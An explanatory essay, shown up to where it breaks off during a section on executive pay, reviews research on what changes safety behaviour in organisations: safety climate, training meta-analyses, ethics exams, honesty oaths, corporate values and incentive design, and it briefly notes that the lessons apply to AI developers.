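# What changes safety behaviour in organisations: values programmes, incentives, staffing and leadership, and what this means for AI developers

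## What safety behaviour is and how researchers measure changes in it

Safety behaviour is anything people do at work that raises or lowers the chance of harm to themselves or to anyone else their work could affect. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in industries such as manufacturing, healthcare and rail, and they disagree about how an organisation can change it. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same question, and most of the available evidence comes from these older industries.

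A manager who wants staff to act more safely has limited money and attention. The same budget could pay for a values programme (an organised effort to change conduct by teaching, stating or pledging values), a bonus tied to safety, extra staff with the right to stop work, or coaching that changes how supervisors talk and decide. Choosing between them depends on studies that measure rather different things under similar names, so the terms need to be defined first.

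### What people do and what they think counts

Suppose a maintenance crew at a chemical plant has to test the air inside a storage tank before anyone climbs in. The supervisor opens every shift by saying "safety first". One night the crew runs late, skips the test and finishes on time. Nobody is hurt, and in the morning the supervisor praises the crew for catching up.

Safety behaviour includes unsafe acts, such as skipping the air test. *Perceptions of Safety at Work* (Griffin and Neal, 2000) separates it into two components. Compliance means following the safety rules, here testing the air. Participation means voluntary acts that support safety, such as objecting when a colleague proposes to skip the test, or telling the next shift that nobody ran it. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 90 studies, also counts whistle-blowing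 and pressing for changes in procedure as participation. It reports a correlation of .46 between compliance and participation. Correlations run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), with a minus sign when one thing falls as the other rises. Compliance and participation are therefore only moderately related, and a plant can easily employ people who follow every rule and never speak up.

Harm is also distinct from behaviour. No one was injured during the night in the tank, so that night's injury log is empty, although the behaviour was dangerous. Researchers have often used "safety performance" for both conduct and accident figures, but Christian and colleagues insist on keeping them separate.

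Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it competes with other goals. Researchers usually measure it by survey. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, describe it as the degree to which employees believe that safety has true priority. Zohar and Luria (2005) look for that priority in the policies managers enact rather than those they formally declare. Griffin and Curcuruto treat climate as a description of the workplace, and attitudes such as fatalism or scepticism about safety as a person's own evaluations. If a supervisor praises a crew for putting the schedule ahead of safety, for example, the crew may correctly report a poor climate even though every member cares a great deal about safety.

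Safety culture is broader than climate and includes an organisation's deeper assumptions, norms and habits about risk. Neal and Griffin make roughly the same distinction in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, where climate covers perceptions of policies, procedures and practices, and culture covers the shared beliefs and norms that govern how a group reacts to risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* links the term to a collective commitment by leaders and individuals to put safety above competing goals. At the chemical plant, culture might be the unspoken understanding that a good crew always finds a way to finish, which new recruits absorb within a month or so. Surveys do not easily capture such understandings, so most of the numbers in this field concern climate.

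The supervisor's praise for the late crew conflicts with the slogan "safety first". The slogan expresses the espoused priority, which is what an organisation says comes first, while the praise reveals the enacted priority, which is what its decisions show comes first. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, observe that most if not all companies espouse safety, since everyone endorses protecting workers' health. Workers therefore learn almost nothing from the slogan alone, and instead watch what happens when safety and output conflict. Consistent with this, Morrow (2009) found that, of three facets of climate among US railway workers, tension between the work and safety had the strongest relationship with the safety behaviour that workers reported.

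Researchers use the term "decoupling" when a formal policy stays in place but daily practice ignores it. For example, a plant's manual may still show inspectors a required air test that workers skip. According to Zohar and Polachek, decoupling lets a company satisfy outside expectations while shielding daily operations from the cost of meeting them. Researchers can also ask staff about the gap. In *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues had 658 nurses rate how well their head nurse's words on safety matched his or her actions, for instance whether the head nurse delivered the consequences he or she had described.

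### From a programme to fewer injuries

If a safety programme affects injuries, it does so by giving people knowledge (how to test the air, and why) or motivation (the willingness to make the effort). Knowledge and motivation change behaviour, and behaviour changes how often people come to harm. Christian and colleagues tested a similar model, in which climate and personality also work through knowledge and motivation, and it fitted the pooled data acceptably.

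Safety knowledge and motivation correlated strongly with safety behaviour by the usual standards of psychology (.61 and .57). Behaviour correlated only −.31 with accidents and injuries, so differences in behaviour accounted for about a tenth of the differences in harm. If knowledge prevented injuries only through behaviour, the predicted correlation between knowledge and injuries would be about −.19 (.61 × −.31). Christian and colleagues found −.11, which they could not distinguish from zero, in three samples totalling 461 people. A training course can therefore produce excellent test scores without changing the injury rate, and test scores are what most course providers find easiest to collect.

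Some of the gain is lost at each link, for different reasons. The crew at the tank knew how to test the air, so more teaching would not have helped. That night, they lacked a reason to accept the delay. Unsafe behaviour leads to harm only some of the time, because luck and physical protection also affect the outcome. Christian and colleagues describe a careless worker who spills a chemical more often than others but is injured no more often, because the employer requires protective clothing.

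Under-reporting means that injuries or near misses occur and nobody records them. Halbesleben and colleagues surveyed nurses three times, six months apart, and found that they had reported on average between 60 and 71 per cent of their injuries to the hospital. A US government audit suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A falling injury count alone therefore cannot show whether work has become safer or workers are reporting less.

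### How large is a change?

Studies of safety programmes use different scales, from audit scores to survey answers. To compare their results, researchers convert each one into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If untrained crews average 70 on a 100-point audit with a standard deviation of 10, and trained crews average 75, the 5-point difference is half a standard deviation, so d = 0.5.

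The plainest way to read d is to convert it to the share of the treated group that does better than the average untreated person. The untrained average of 70 is half a standard deviation below the trained crews' average, so if scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, 69 per cent of trained crews score above 70. Half would have done so without training, so training raised an extra 19 crews in every hundred above that score. The conversions below come from *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a guide for education researchers that also gives the correlation corresponding to each d.

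| Effect size d | Share of treated group above the untreated average | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 58% | .10 |
| 0.5 | 69% | .24 |
| 0.8 | 79% | .37 |

The percentages assume a bell curve. That works tolerably for audit scores and surveys but badly for injury counts, because in most workplaces most people have no injuries in a given year and a few have several. The same gain also moves some crews further up the ranking than others. An improvement of half a standard deviation lifts a crew from the 50th percentile to the 69th, but it lifts a crew at the 5th percentile only to the 13th. If the worst crews cause most of the danger, a respectable average d may do little to reduce it.

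A large d from a poor study also counts for less than a small d from a good one. For example, the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a website that reviews research on education programmes, gives more weight to a large randomised experiment with an effect of 0.20 than to a small matched experiment with an effect of 0.90.

### Which studies deserve more trust

The survey correlation is the weakest of the common research designs. Researchers ask workers about safety climate and about their own conduct or injuries, then check whether the answers correlate. Of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled, only 12 were longitudinal field studies, which follow people over time. At the level of individual workers, 92 per cent of the outcome measures were the workers' own reports. The data give little support to the suspicion that these correlations arise because cheerful people give cheerful answers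 to every question. Among work groups, climate correlated −.42 with injuries in medical and official records and only −.21 with injuries that workers reported themselves, though the smaller figure came from just two samples. The more serious weakness is that a correlation does not show what causes what.

A before-and-after study is better because it at least measures a change, but it cannot show what would have happened without the programme. *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions* illustrates this with a programme against aggression in schools. In one scenario, the aggression score rises from 17.7 to 23.8 in schools with the programme, and anyone looking at those schools alone would conclude that the programme had failed or even done harm. But the score rises from 17.6 to 27.4 in the comparison schools, so the programme had cut the increase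 by more than a third. In safety work, before-and-after studies more often make a programme look more effective than it was, because managers tend to launch programmes after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary whatever they do.

In a natural experiment, an event that the workers did not choose, such as a new law, changes conditions for one group but not for a similar group. Researchers can then compare the two groups without having set up the difference themselves. For example, if a regulator required plants with more than 50 workers to appoint a safety officer, a researcher could compare plants just above that threshold with plants just below it. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups are similar, which the researcher has to argue for.

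In a randomised trial, researchers assign the programme at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Zohar and Polachek did this with supervisors in a manufacturing company, giving some of them feedback on how they talked to their crews and others none. In the group without feedback, nothing changed significantly except the workers' reported safety behaviour. Researchers who only compared the feedback group before and after would therefore have credited the feedback with a change that also happened without it. Trials tend to be short and to take place in one willing company, and they cannot test changes that affect all staff at once, such as a new chief executive. For such changes, a natural experiment is often the best available evidence.

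### Do poor climates cause injuries, or injuries poor climates?

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that much of the survey evidence could not support the usual conclusion that a good climate prevents injuries, because the injuries had happened before the climate survey. This was true of 42 of the 53 results they gathered. Most of the original researchers had nevertheless treated climate as the cause.

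Injuries may well affect safety climate. Suppose a worker collapses in the tank a month after that late night. The crew will rate the plant's safety lower in the next survey, and a researcher who compares that survey with the past year's accidents will find an injury alongside a poor climate that the injury partly caused.

Among groups of workers, Beus and colleagues found a correlation between safety climate and injuries of −.29 when injuries came first and −.24 when climate came first. They call the difference very small, and it is weak evidence because it rests on only ten results for one order and eleven for the other. Results also varied widely between studies for both orders. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the reverse, −.33 when climate came first and −.22 when injuries came first, but it mixed individual perceptions with those of whole groups. The safest conclusion is that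 climate and injuries influence each other, so a manager can learn very little from a single survey correlation about how many injuries a better climate would prevent.

One part of climate, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety, did not follow this pattern. It correlated −.30 with later injuries and −.22 with earlier ones, and it was the only component whose link with later injuries was consistent across studies. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to reduce harm by changing what managers do.

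Beus and colleagues found that many climate questionnaires ask whether the job is dangerous, which is true for a firefighter or an oil-rig worker however well the employer behaves. Injuries correlated more strongly with answers to that question than with overall climate scores, so including it inflates the apparent link between climate and injuries. They also found that climate scores predicted injuries less well when injuries were counted over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to present risk.

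Even when researchers measure a ward's climate before they count injuries, a correlation between the two does not prove that the climate caused the injuries. Among the nurses in Halbesleben and colleagues' study, the number of injuries in one six-month period correlated .67 with the number in the next. A ward with many injuries last year probably has a poor climate now and will probably have many injuries next year, so the climate could predict the later injuries without causing any of them. Researchers can address this problem only with a comparison group, whether they assign it at random or it arises by accident.

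There are four competing views on how managers should improve safety behaviour. The first is that staff act more safely once they understand the risks and share a commitment to avoiding harm, so training and stated values come first. The second emphasises incentives, on the grounds that people do what the organisation pays, promotes and praises them for. The third emphasises leadership, on the grounds that staff learn the real priorities from what their supervisors do every day, especially when work is late. The fourth is that safety depends on having enough competent people, giving them the authority to stop work, and having outsiders check it, and that persuasion does fairly little.

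## The view that shared values and training change conduct

The crew that skipped the air test broke a written rule. People who put values first expect a stricter rule and more inspections to fail where they matter most. Suppose the crew's next job is a tank that held a chemical the manual never mentions, on a night when no supervisor is on site. The manual gives them no rule to follow, but workers who understand why the air test exists, and who would be ashamed to send a colleague into bad air, will probably stop and ask.

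Economists make a similar argument about contracts. An employer cannot foresee every choice staff will face, and often cannot prove afterwards that someone cut a corner. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, give the example of an employee at a firm known for its customer care. Taking slightly less care saves the employee effort, nobody can prove the lapse, and the firm's reputation suffers only much later, so bonuses and penalties are hard to tie to the quality of care. Their solution is to treat good service as a value that staff always respect, rather than a goal to weigh against profit. This attracts recruits who already share the value. It also lets colleagues enforce it, because they can shun someone for conduct they have seen but could not prove in court. The argument fits safety well, since a skipped air test usually leaves no trace. But Guiso and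 colleagues add that such a norm holds only if most people share it and those at the top follow it.

Killingsworth (2012), a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, argues in *Modeling the Message* that a programme built on monitoring and punishment encourages staff to ask what would happen to them if they broke a rule, and therefore to break it whenever the consequences look minor. Values, he argues, still guide staff when nobody is watching, which is most of the time at work. He cites two large studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues, who attributed more than 80 per cent of employees' compliance choices to their sense of right and wrong and their belief that the employer's authority was legitimate. Fear of punishment and hope of reward accounted for less than 20 per cent. If employees described their own motives, as they usually do in such research, these figures overstate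 the influence of values, since few people like to say that they behave well only out of fear.

Killingsworth also describes a study of whistle-blowing that is relevant to safety participation. Most people were willing to report a violation that offended their values, and an incentive made very little difference. Incentives mattered a good deal when people did not see the violation as immoral. A company that wants staff to report technical breaches may therefore have to explain why those breaches hurt people, or pay for the reports.

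### Values-oriented and compliance-oriented programmes

Companies put these ideas into practice through ethics programmes, which usually combine a written code, training and a channel for reporting misconduct. A compliance-oriented programme teaches the rules, monitors staff and punishes breaches, while a values-oriented programme teaches the principles behind the rules and asks staff to apply them with judgement. At the chemical plant, a compliance-oriented trainer would drill the crew on the entry permit and warn that a missing signature means dismissal, while a values-oriented trainer would explain how bad air harms people and discuss the crew's responsibility to the next shift.

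Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed employees at six large American companies and concluded that a values-based approach works best. This approach was associated with less unethical behaviour, more requests for advice and greater willingness to bring managers bad news. The worst results came where employees believed the programme existed only to protect top management from blame, or where the culture demanded unquestioning obedience. According to Killingsworth's account of the survey, the type of programme mattered less than what employees experienced every day, such as fair treatment, open discussion of ethical problems and bosses who seemed to mean what they said.

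Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, studied one large financial services company. Employees who saw its programme as values-oriented gave better answers on seven outcomes, while those who saw it as compliance-oriented did so on four. Willingness to report misconduct depended on the combination of the two orientations, so rules and values are not simply rivals.

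These are survey correlations, and the same employees described both the programme and its results. Weaver and Treviño measured how employees saw the programme, which may differ from how the company designed it. A company could copy a values-oriented curriculum and still have staff who think it is there to protect the company legally.

An experiment that Killingsworth describes comes closer to showing cause and effect. Business students played managers who read a memo from the chief executive and later filed an insurance claim. The memo, assigned at random, praised either a culture of doing whatever it takes to compete or a culture of doing what is right. Among students who assumed that business is basically moral, those who read the competitive memo were 33 times as likely to inflate the claim as the average participant. Students who thought business rather immoral rarely inflated it, whichever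 memo they read. Stated values can evidently affect conduct, at least in a short role-play. But every student read one of the two memos, so the experiment cannot show whether the ethical memo improved conduct or the competitive memo worsened it.

### What safety training achieves

There is much more research on safety training than on ethics programmes. It only partly tests the values view, because most courses teach technical skills alongside, or instead of, a commitment to safety. Two recent meta-analyses summarise this research.

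Two meta-analyses found that safety training has large effects on learning and much smaller effects on later outcomes. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) gathered 666 effects from 157 independent studies across industries in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* They report their results as δ, which meta-analysts usually reserve for an effect size d adjusted upwards for unreliable measurement. Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022) pooled 100 samples from 90 reports in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*. They defined training broadly, including lectures, simulations, videos and leadership courses. They did not adjust for unreliable measurement because too few studies gave the necessary figures, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

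| Outcome | Bisbey and colleagues (δ) | Hutchinson and colleagues (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees' reactions to the course | 0.92 | |
| Learning, or safety knowledge | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| Motivation to work safely | | 0.78 |
| Use of the training on the job | 0.61 | |
| Compliance with safety rules | | 0.52 |
| Safety climate | | 0.32 |
| Participation, such as raising concerns | | 0.25 |
| Safety indicators overall | 0.26 | |
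| Organisational safety | 0.20 | |
| Individual health and well-being | 0.15 | |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.18 means that 88 per cent of trained people know more than the average untrained person. An effect of 0.61 means that 73 per cent do better on the job, and an effect of 0.26 means that 60 per cent do better on safety indicators.

The effect of training varies widely between studies. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that, after allowing for chance, the true effect on compliance had a standard deviation of 0.66 across studies, which is larger than the average effect of 0.52. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, about one training programme in five leaves compliance unchanged or makes it worse. The same calculation gives roughly one in five for participation and for climate. A manager can reasonably buy a course because of the average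 effect, but the course could easily fail to help.

Many of the studies were also weak. Of the 100 samples, 59 had no control group, so Hutchinson and colleagues had to compare scores before and after the course. They found no significant difference between the results of stronger and weaker designs. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimated gap for knowledge was as large as 1.38 and still not significant, so the comparison could not rule out large differences.

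Results also depended on how dangerous the industry was. Hutchinson and colleagues classed an industry as high-risk, as they did healthcare, if its main hazards were things like violence, transport accidents, fires or harmful substances. Low-risk industries, such as food service, mostly had slips, falls and strains. Training raised compliance by 0.98 in low-risk industries but by only 0.38 in high-risk ones. Participation rose by 0.74 in low-risk industries, while the gain of 0.13 in high-risk ones was too small to distinguish from zero. Attitudes improved more in high-risk industries, where motivation rose by 1.12, compared with 0.39 in low-risk ones. Climate improved only in high-risk industries.

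Hutchinson and colleagues had expected smaller gains in high-risk industries because of risk homeostasis, a theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep danger at a level they accept. Drivers slow down in fog, for example, and workers near obvious hazards may already be so careful that training has little to add. This could explain the results for behaviour. For attitudes, they suggested instead that warnings are easier to believe where people can see the danger. Training length did not explain either pattern.

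In the industries where mistakes are most serious, training increased motivation a great deal but improved safe behaviour rather little. This is a problem for the view that commitment drives conduct, because behaviour should have improved more if lack of motivation had been the main obstacle. The evidence is limited, since the motivation figures come from nine samples and only 510 people, and different studies measured different outcomes.

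### Why the effects shrink

Training specialists often sort the effects of training into Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether trainees liked the course, what they learned, what they did differently at work, and what changed for the organisation. Effects usually get smaller from the second level to the fourth, and both meta-analyses fit that pattern fairly well.

Part of the reason is that some measures are closer to the course content than others. A test at the end of a course on tank entry covers what the instructor has just explained. Behaviour on the job also depends on factors such as whether the gas meter works, whether the schedule leaves ten minutes to use it and whether the supervisor minds the delay. Raising a concern takes still more effort because nobody requires it, and Hutchinson and colleagues give this as the probable reason participation improved least.

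Injuries depend on chance and on other people, so they are the hardest outcome to change and to study. Hutchinson and colleagues found only three training studies that reported accidents or injuries, and excluded them. A plant that averages ten injuries a year will record anything from about four to seventeen in a given year by chance alone, so a course that prevented a fifth of them would barely show in one plant's figures. Chance also widens the spread of the outcome, which shrinks the effect size d, because d is the change divided by that spread. An effect of 0.26 on safety indicators may therefore represent a good deal of prevented harm.

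Bisbey and colleagues found generally weaker effects where training aimed to protect people outside the workforce. A likely explanation is that workers have more personal reason to apply training that protects themselves, such as how to test the air, than training that protects others, such as how to check a patient's dose. If so, values are needed most where training has shown the least effect. That would include AI development, where mistakes would mostly harm outsiders.

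### Ethics in a licensing exam

Surveys and course tests don't show whether people behave differently years later, when money is at stake. Kowaleski, an accounting researcher, told Insurance Journal (*Teaching Ethics*, 2019) that the main obstacle had been observing both the training and the later behaviour. Researchers can get round this in finance, because American investment advisers must pass an exam and their misconduct is recorded.

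Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied a 2010 change to the qualifying exam for financial advisers, which replaced some of the material on rules and ethics with technical material. They used records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives to compare advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. Those who had passed the exam before the change were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who passed after it.

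The exam study by Kowaleski and colleagues is the best evidence for the values view, because it measures real conduct and the advisers did not choose how much ethics their exam would contain. About 7 per cent of American advisers had a misconduct record between 2005 and 2015, and cutting a rate like that by a quarter would mean just under two fewer offenders per hundred advisers. Advisers who sat the older exam also entered the profession earlier, so the result depends on the two groups not differing in other important ways. Kowaleski and colleagues report that the change in who chose to qualify does not explain the result.

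The exam tested rules and ethics together, so it is hard to tell which of them affected conduct. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam changed advisers' sense of what conduct is acceptable, as well as making them aware of particular rules. Sutherland suggested to MIT Sloan, his business school, that ethics training makes advisers value their reputation more and find misconduct more psychologically uncomfortable. Candidates also had to study the material or lose the chance to practise, unlike people on most workplace courses, and this may have contributed to the effect.

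Advisers who passed the ethics-heavy exam were also more likely to leave employers hit by scandal, and their departures predicted future scandals. Leaving is a sensible way for individuals to act on their values, but the employer loses the staff most likely to object, so teaching ethics to individuals could make the worst organisations slightly worse.

In a second study in finance, Harms (2018) ran an ethics training programme inside a Dutch bank and then sent people posing as customers to ask the trained advisers for advice. A substantial share of the advice was unethical, and the training made no detectable difference.

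### Oaths

An oath is a simple form of values programme. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) report a trial with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, proposed and selected by 44 expert researchers, and others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven produced no significant improvement, even though the groups averaged nearly a thousand people each.

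The wording of an oath clearly matters. Neither experts nor laypeople managed to predict which oaths would be most effective, though the experts came closer. Zickfeld and colleagues conclude, as quoted by the BPS Research Digest, that oaths are a cheap and unobtrusive way to reduce dishonesty. Smaller experiments also found that oaths reduce cheating. In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, seven preregistered online studies in Britain, Mexico and the United States showed that people who could sign an honesty oath cheated less, while a commitment to another participant made no difference.

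In all these experiments, people took the oath shortly before they were tempted, and they were alone at a screen with small sums at stake. An employee who swears an oath on joining a company faces temptation months or years later, among colleagues who may be giving in to it themselves.

The Netherlands offers a test under those conditions. It was the first country to legally require an ethics oath in finance, initially for senior executives and, since 2015, for every employee. Bankers promise, among other things, to make customers' interests central, and can face disciplinary proceedings if they do not. *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (DutchNews, 2016) described research in which two thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

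Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent 51 trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks between August 2019 and March 2020. The shoppers each said they wanted to buy an €8,000 car, had €12,000 in savings and were considering a loan. The good advice was to use the savings, because a standard Dutch calculator recommends keeping about €3,800 in reserve, and the rest would cover the car. A loan would have earned the bank more. After each visit, the shopper rated how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and the savings.

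The researchers randomly assigned branches to three versions of the visit, with 67 branches in each. In the first, the shopper only presented the problem, and 46.3 per cent of advisers pushed the loan harder than the savings. In the second, the shopper began by asking what the banker's oath was for, and 29.9 per cent did so. In the third, the shopper asked how the bank protected its customers' interests without mentioning the oath, and 35.8 per cent did so, which was not significantly different from the first version.

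Reminding advisers of the oath helped, but the trial cannot show what the oath itself did, because every adviser in the country had sworn it, leaving no comparison group. Nearly half of the advisers in the trial still steered a customer towards an unnecessary loan when the oath was not mentioned. The effect of the reminder also rests on a difference of 11 branches (31 against 20), and the average strength of the advice did not change significantly. Advisers mostly moved from favouring the loan to favouring neither option. They may also have behaved better simply because a customer who asks about the oath seems more likely to complain.

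Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch policy experts, many of them in regulation, to predict the results before they came out. The experts expected the reminder of the oath to cut loan-pushing by 26 percentage points, but the reminder cut it by 16. They also expected the question about customers' interests to work, though its effect was not reliable. People who design rules for an industry may well expect too much from appeals to its values.

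### When stated values are only words

Critics of values programmes see results like these as decoupling, in which a company runs a programme without changing its daily decisions. *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, a page by Ethical Systems on business ethics research, lists as an open question whether the formal parts of a programme give an organisation a false sense of being ethical. If they do, having a programme could be worse than having none.

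Guiso and colleagues compared the values that large American companies in the S&P 500 share index advertised on their websites with how those companies performed. They found that 85 per cent had a section on corporate values. Innovation appeared on 80 per cent of the sites, and integrity and respect each appeared on 70 per cent. Advertising these values had no detectable relation to profitability, stock market value or the number of class-action lawsuits. The one exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at companies that advertised integrity. In an early draft, they also reported that the values companies advertised did not match those their employees and managers held.

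They then used a Great Place to Work Institute survey that asked full-time staff at 679 companies to rate statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Companies whose staff agreed more strongly had higher stock market values relative to their assets. When perceived integrity was one standard deviation higher, this measure was 0.19 or 0.47 standard deviations higher, depending on how Guiso and colleagues corrected for contented employees' tendency to answer every question favourably. In the version they published in 2015, proclaimed values again appeared irrelevant, while trust in top managers was linked to performance.

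The contrast supports the critics, though less strongly than it may appear. When nearly every company claims integrity, the claim can hardly distinguish good companies from bad ones, whatever effect it has within a particular company. The outcomes measured were also mostly financial, and Guiso and colleagues say that their correlations do not prove causation. Success might, for example, make managers easier to trust.

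### Do values work when companies act on them?

Defenders of values programmes accept most of this, but argue that a programme works when the company follows through on it, and that the failures come from companies that did not. Treviño and colleagues count consistency between policies and actions among the critical ingredients of a values-based approach. Killingsworth cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which companies whose compliance programmes met all nine of its requirements scored more than twice as high on employees' trust in their leaders as companies that met fewer, and their employees saw less misconduct. However, KPMG did not assign programmes at random, and companies that met all nine requirements were probably better run to begin with. Killingsworth also cites a study by the Corporate Executive Board, a research company, in which differences in formal controls did not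 seem to affect misconduct much. The best predictor of misconduct was fear of retaliation for speaking up.

The reply is hard to test, because anyone can explain away a failed programme by saying the company did not mean it. A fair test needs a measure of a company's values that does not depend on the result. Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues, in *Nothing to fear*, used one that other researchers had built from earnings calls, in which executives answer questions from financial analysts. Software counted words and phrases linked to five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. Answers to analysts are harder to script than a website, so they may reveal more of what executives care about, although executives may not act on what they say.

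Haga and colleagues compared these scores with official penalties for violations against employees, about four fifths of which concerned workplace safety, at 1,747 American companies from 2002 to 2018. Companies with higher scores were less likely to be fined in a given year. They also had fewer fines and lower total fines on average, counting companies with no fines as zero. The study's coefficient implies that the odds of a fine were about a fifth lower for each standard deviation increase in the culture score, a sizeable difference. Haga and colleagues describe this as a fall of 23 percentage points in the likelihood of a penalty, which cannot be right because regulators fined companies in only 16 per cent of company-years.

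The link also appeared in injury records. At individual sites in hazardous industries, a culture score one standard deviation higher was associated with about one fewer injury or illness a year per 100 full-time workers. When Haga and colleagues combined each company's sites, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant for days lost or restricted through injury.

The breakdown by type of value does not support the view that ethical values drive safe conduct. Integrity, respect and teamwork together had no significant relation to fines, while innovation and quality did. On a different measure, based on the wording of annual reports, collaborative language was also significantly linked to fines, so the finding is not settled. But if shared moral commitment were the main cause of safe conduct, integrity and respect should have had the clearest relation to fines.

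Haga and colleagues suggest that companies with stronger cultures spend more on safety. They found that these companies had higher overheads per employee than their sales would predict, but did not differ on measures of workload. Overheads are a poor measure of safety spending because they also include advertising and head-office salaries. If the explanation is right, though, values may help mainly by persuading executives to pay for equipment and maintenance, and a company that paid for these for another reason could expect much the same result.

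## The view that people do what is rewarded

If values protect workers mainly by persuading executives to spend money, a company might do better to change what it rewards. On this view, staff do what earns them pay, promotion and praise, even when their official instructions differ. The crew that skipped the air test, and whose supervisor then praised them for catching up, will probably skip it again the next time they run late.

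The argument applies to conscientious staff as well as greedy or careless ones. A conscientious worker still has to choose between finishing a job and checking it again, and learns from past rewards which choice the employer prefers. Rewarding safety as well is difficult because employers can usually measure output much better than safety. A plant can count the tanks a crew cleans in a week, but it cannot count the accidents that the crew's care prevented.

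### Why a bonus for output can make work more dangerous

Economists used to analyse incentive pay as if each employee did only one thing, so a stronger bonus meant more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They mention the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as encouraging curiosity.

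The model is easiest to follow with two tasks. An employee puts effort p into production and effort s into safety. The employer has a measure of production, x, which equals p plus some random error, and has no measure of safety. It pays a wage

w = β + αx

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured output. Effort has a personal cost that depends only on the total, p + s, so an hour of safety work is exactly as tiring as an hour of production.

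An extra hour of production earns the employee α, while an extra hour of safety work earns nothing. If α is above zero, the employee does best by putting every hour into production. If α is zero, the two tasks pay the same, so the employee is willing to divide the hours as the employer wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus, even for an employee who does not mind an unpredictable income.

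Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week. Each hour of production is worth 1 to the company. Each of the first 10 hours of safety work is worth 5, because those hours catch the worst hazards, and further safety work is worth nothing. On a flat salary, the employee does as the company asks and spends 30 hours on production and 10 on safety, which is worth 30 + 50 = 80. The company then adds a bonus for production alone. Each hour of safety work now reduces the employee's bonus, so the employee spends all 40 hours on production and the total value falls to 40. The bonus looks like a success because measured output rises by a third, from 30 to 40. But the employee would have to work 80 hours on production alone to match the original value.

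In this version of the model even a tiny bonus does all the damage, because the employee has no other reason to prefer one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general version, in which production crowds out safety only partly. Suppose each extra hour of production displaces k hours of safety work. If the company can measure output exactly, the best bonus per hour of production is

α = B₁ − kB₂

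where B₁ is the value of one more hour of production and B₂ the value of one more hour of safety work. With the values above, 1 and 5, a k of 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.5, which is half what the output is worth. At a k of 0.2 the best bonus is zero, and above that the company would gain by penalising output. If the two tasks help each other, for example because a tidy site is also quicker to work on, k is negative and the company should pay a larger bonus than the output alone would justify. The case against output bonuses therefore depends on how much production and safety compete, which varies between jobs.

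The employer can also separate the tasks. Four employees on flat salaries who each divide their week 30/10 are worth 320 to the company. If one of them does all 40 hours of the safety work on a salary while the other three do only production, the total is still 320, and the company can now pay those three a bonus without drawing anyone away from safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers should generally put easily measured tasks in one job and poorly measured tasks in another. A separate tester could carry out the air test, but the employer could not separate out the care a worker takes while climbing into the tank.

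A flat salary removes one reason to neglect safety but doesn't give employees a reason to work safely. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will let the employer direct it. An employee who dislikes safety checks would still skimp on them on a flat salary, so the case for weaker incentives relies on employees having some of the commitment that values programmes try to teach. Flat pay also leaves other rewards in place. If a company pays everyone the same but promotes whoever produces the most, the employee in the example has much the same reason to work 40 hours on production.

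### Safety targets in executives' pay

Many companies now tie part of their executives' pay to safety or other social goals. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, Schmid and Wang, 2024) examined the pay disclosures of 7,045 listed US companies from 2006 to 2021. The share with an environmental or social target rose from 6.5 per cent to 25.7 per cent, and 44 per cent of these schemes included employee safety.

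Michaely and colleagues distinguish explicit incentives, which tie pay by formula to a measured target, from implicit ones, which depend on a qualitative target or the board's judgement. In 2021, for example, Astec Industries used an explicit incentive, basing 15 per cent of its annual cash bonus on keeping injuries below 1.26 per 100 full-time workers. Apple used an implicit one that year, under which its pay committee could raise or lower bonuses by up to 10 per cent on environmental and social grounds.

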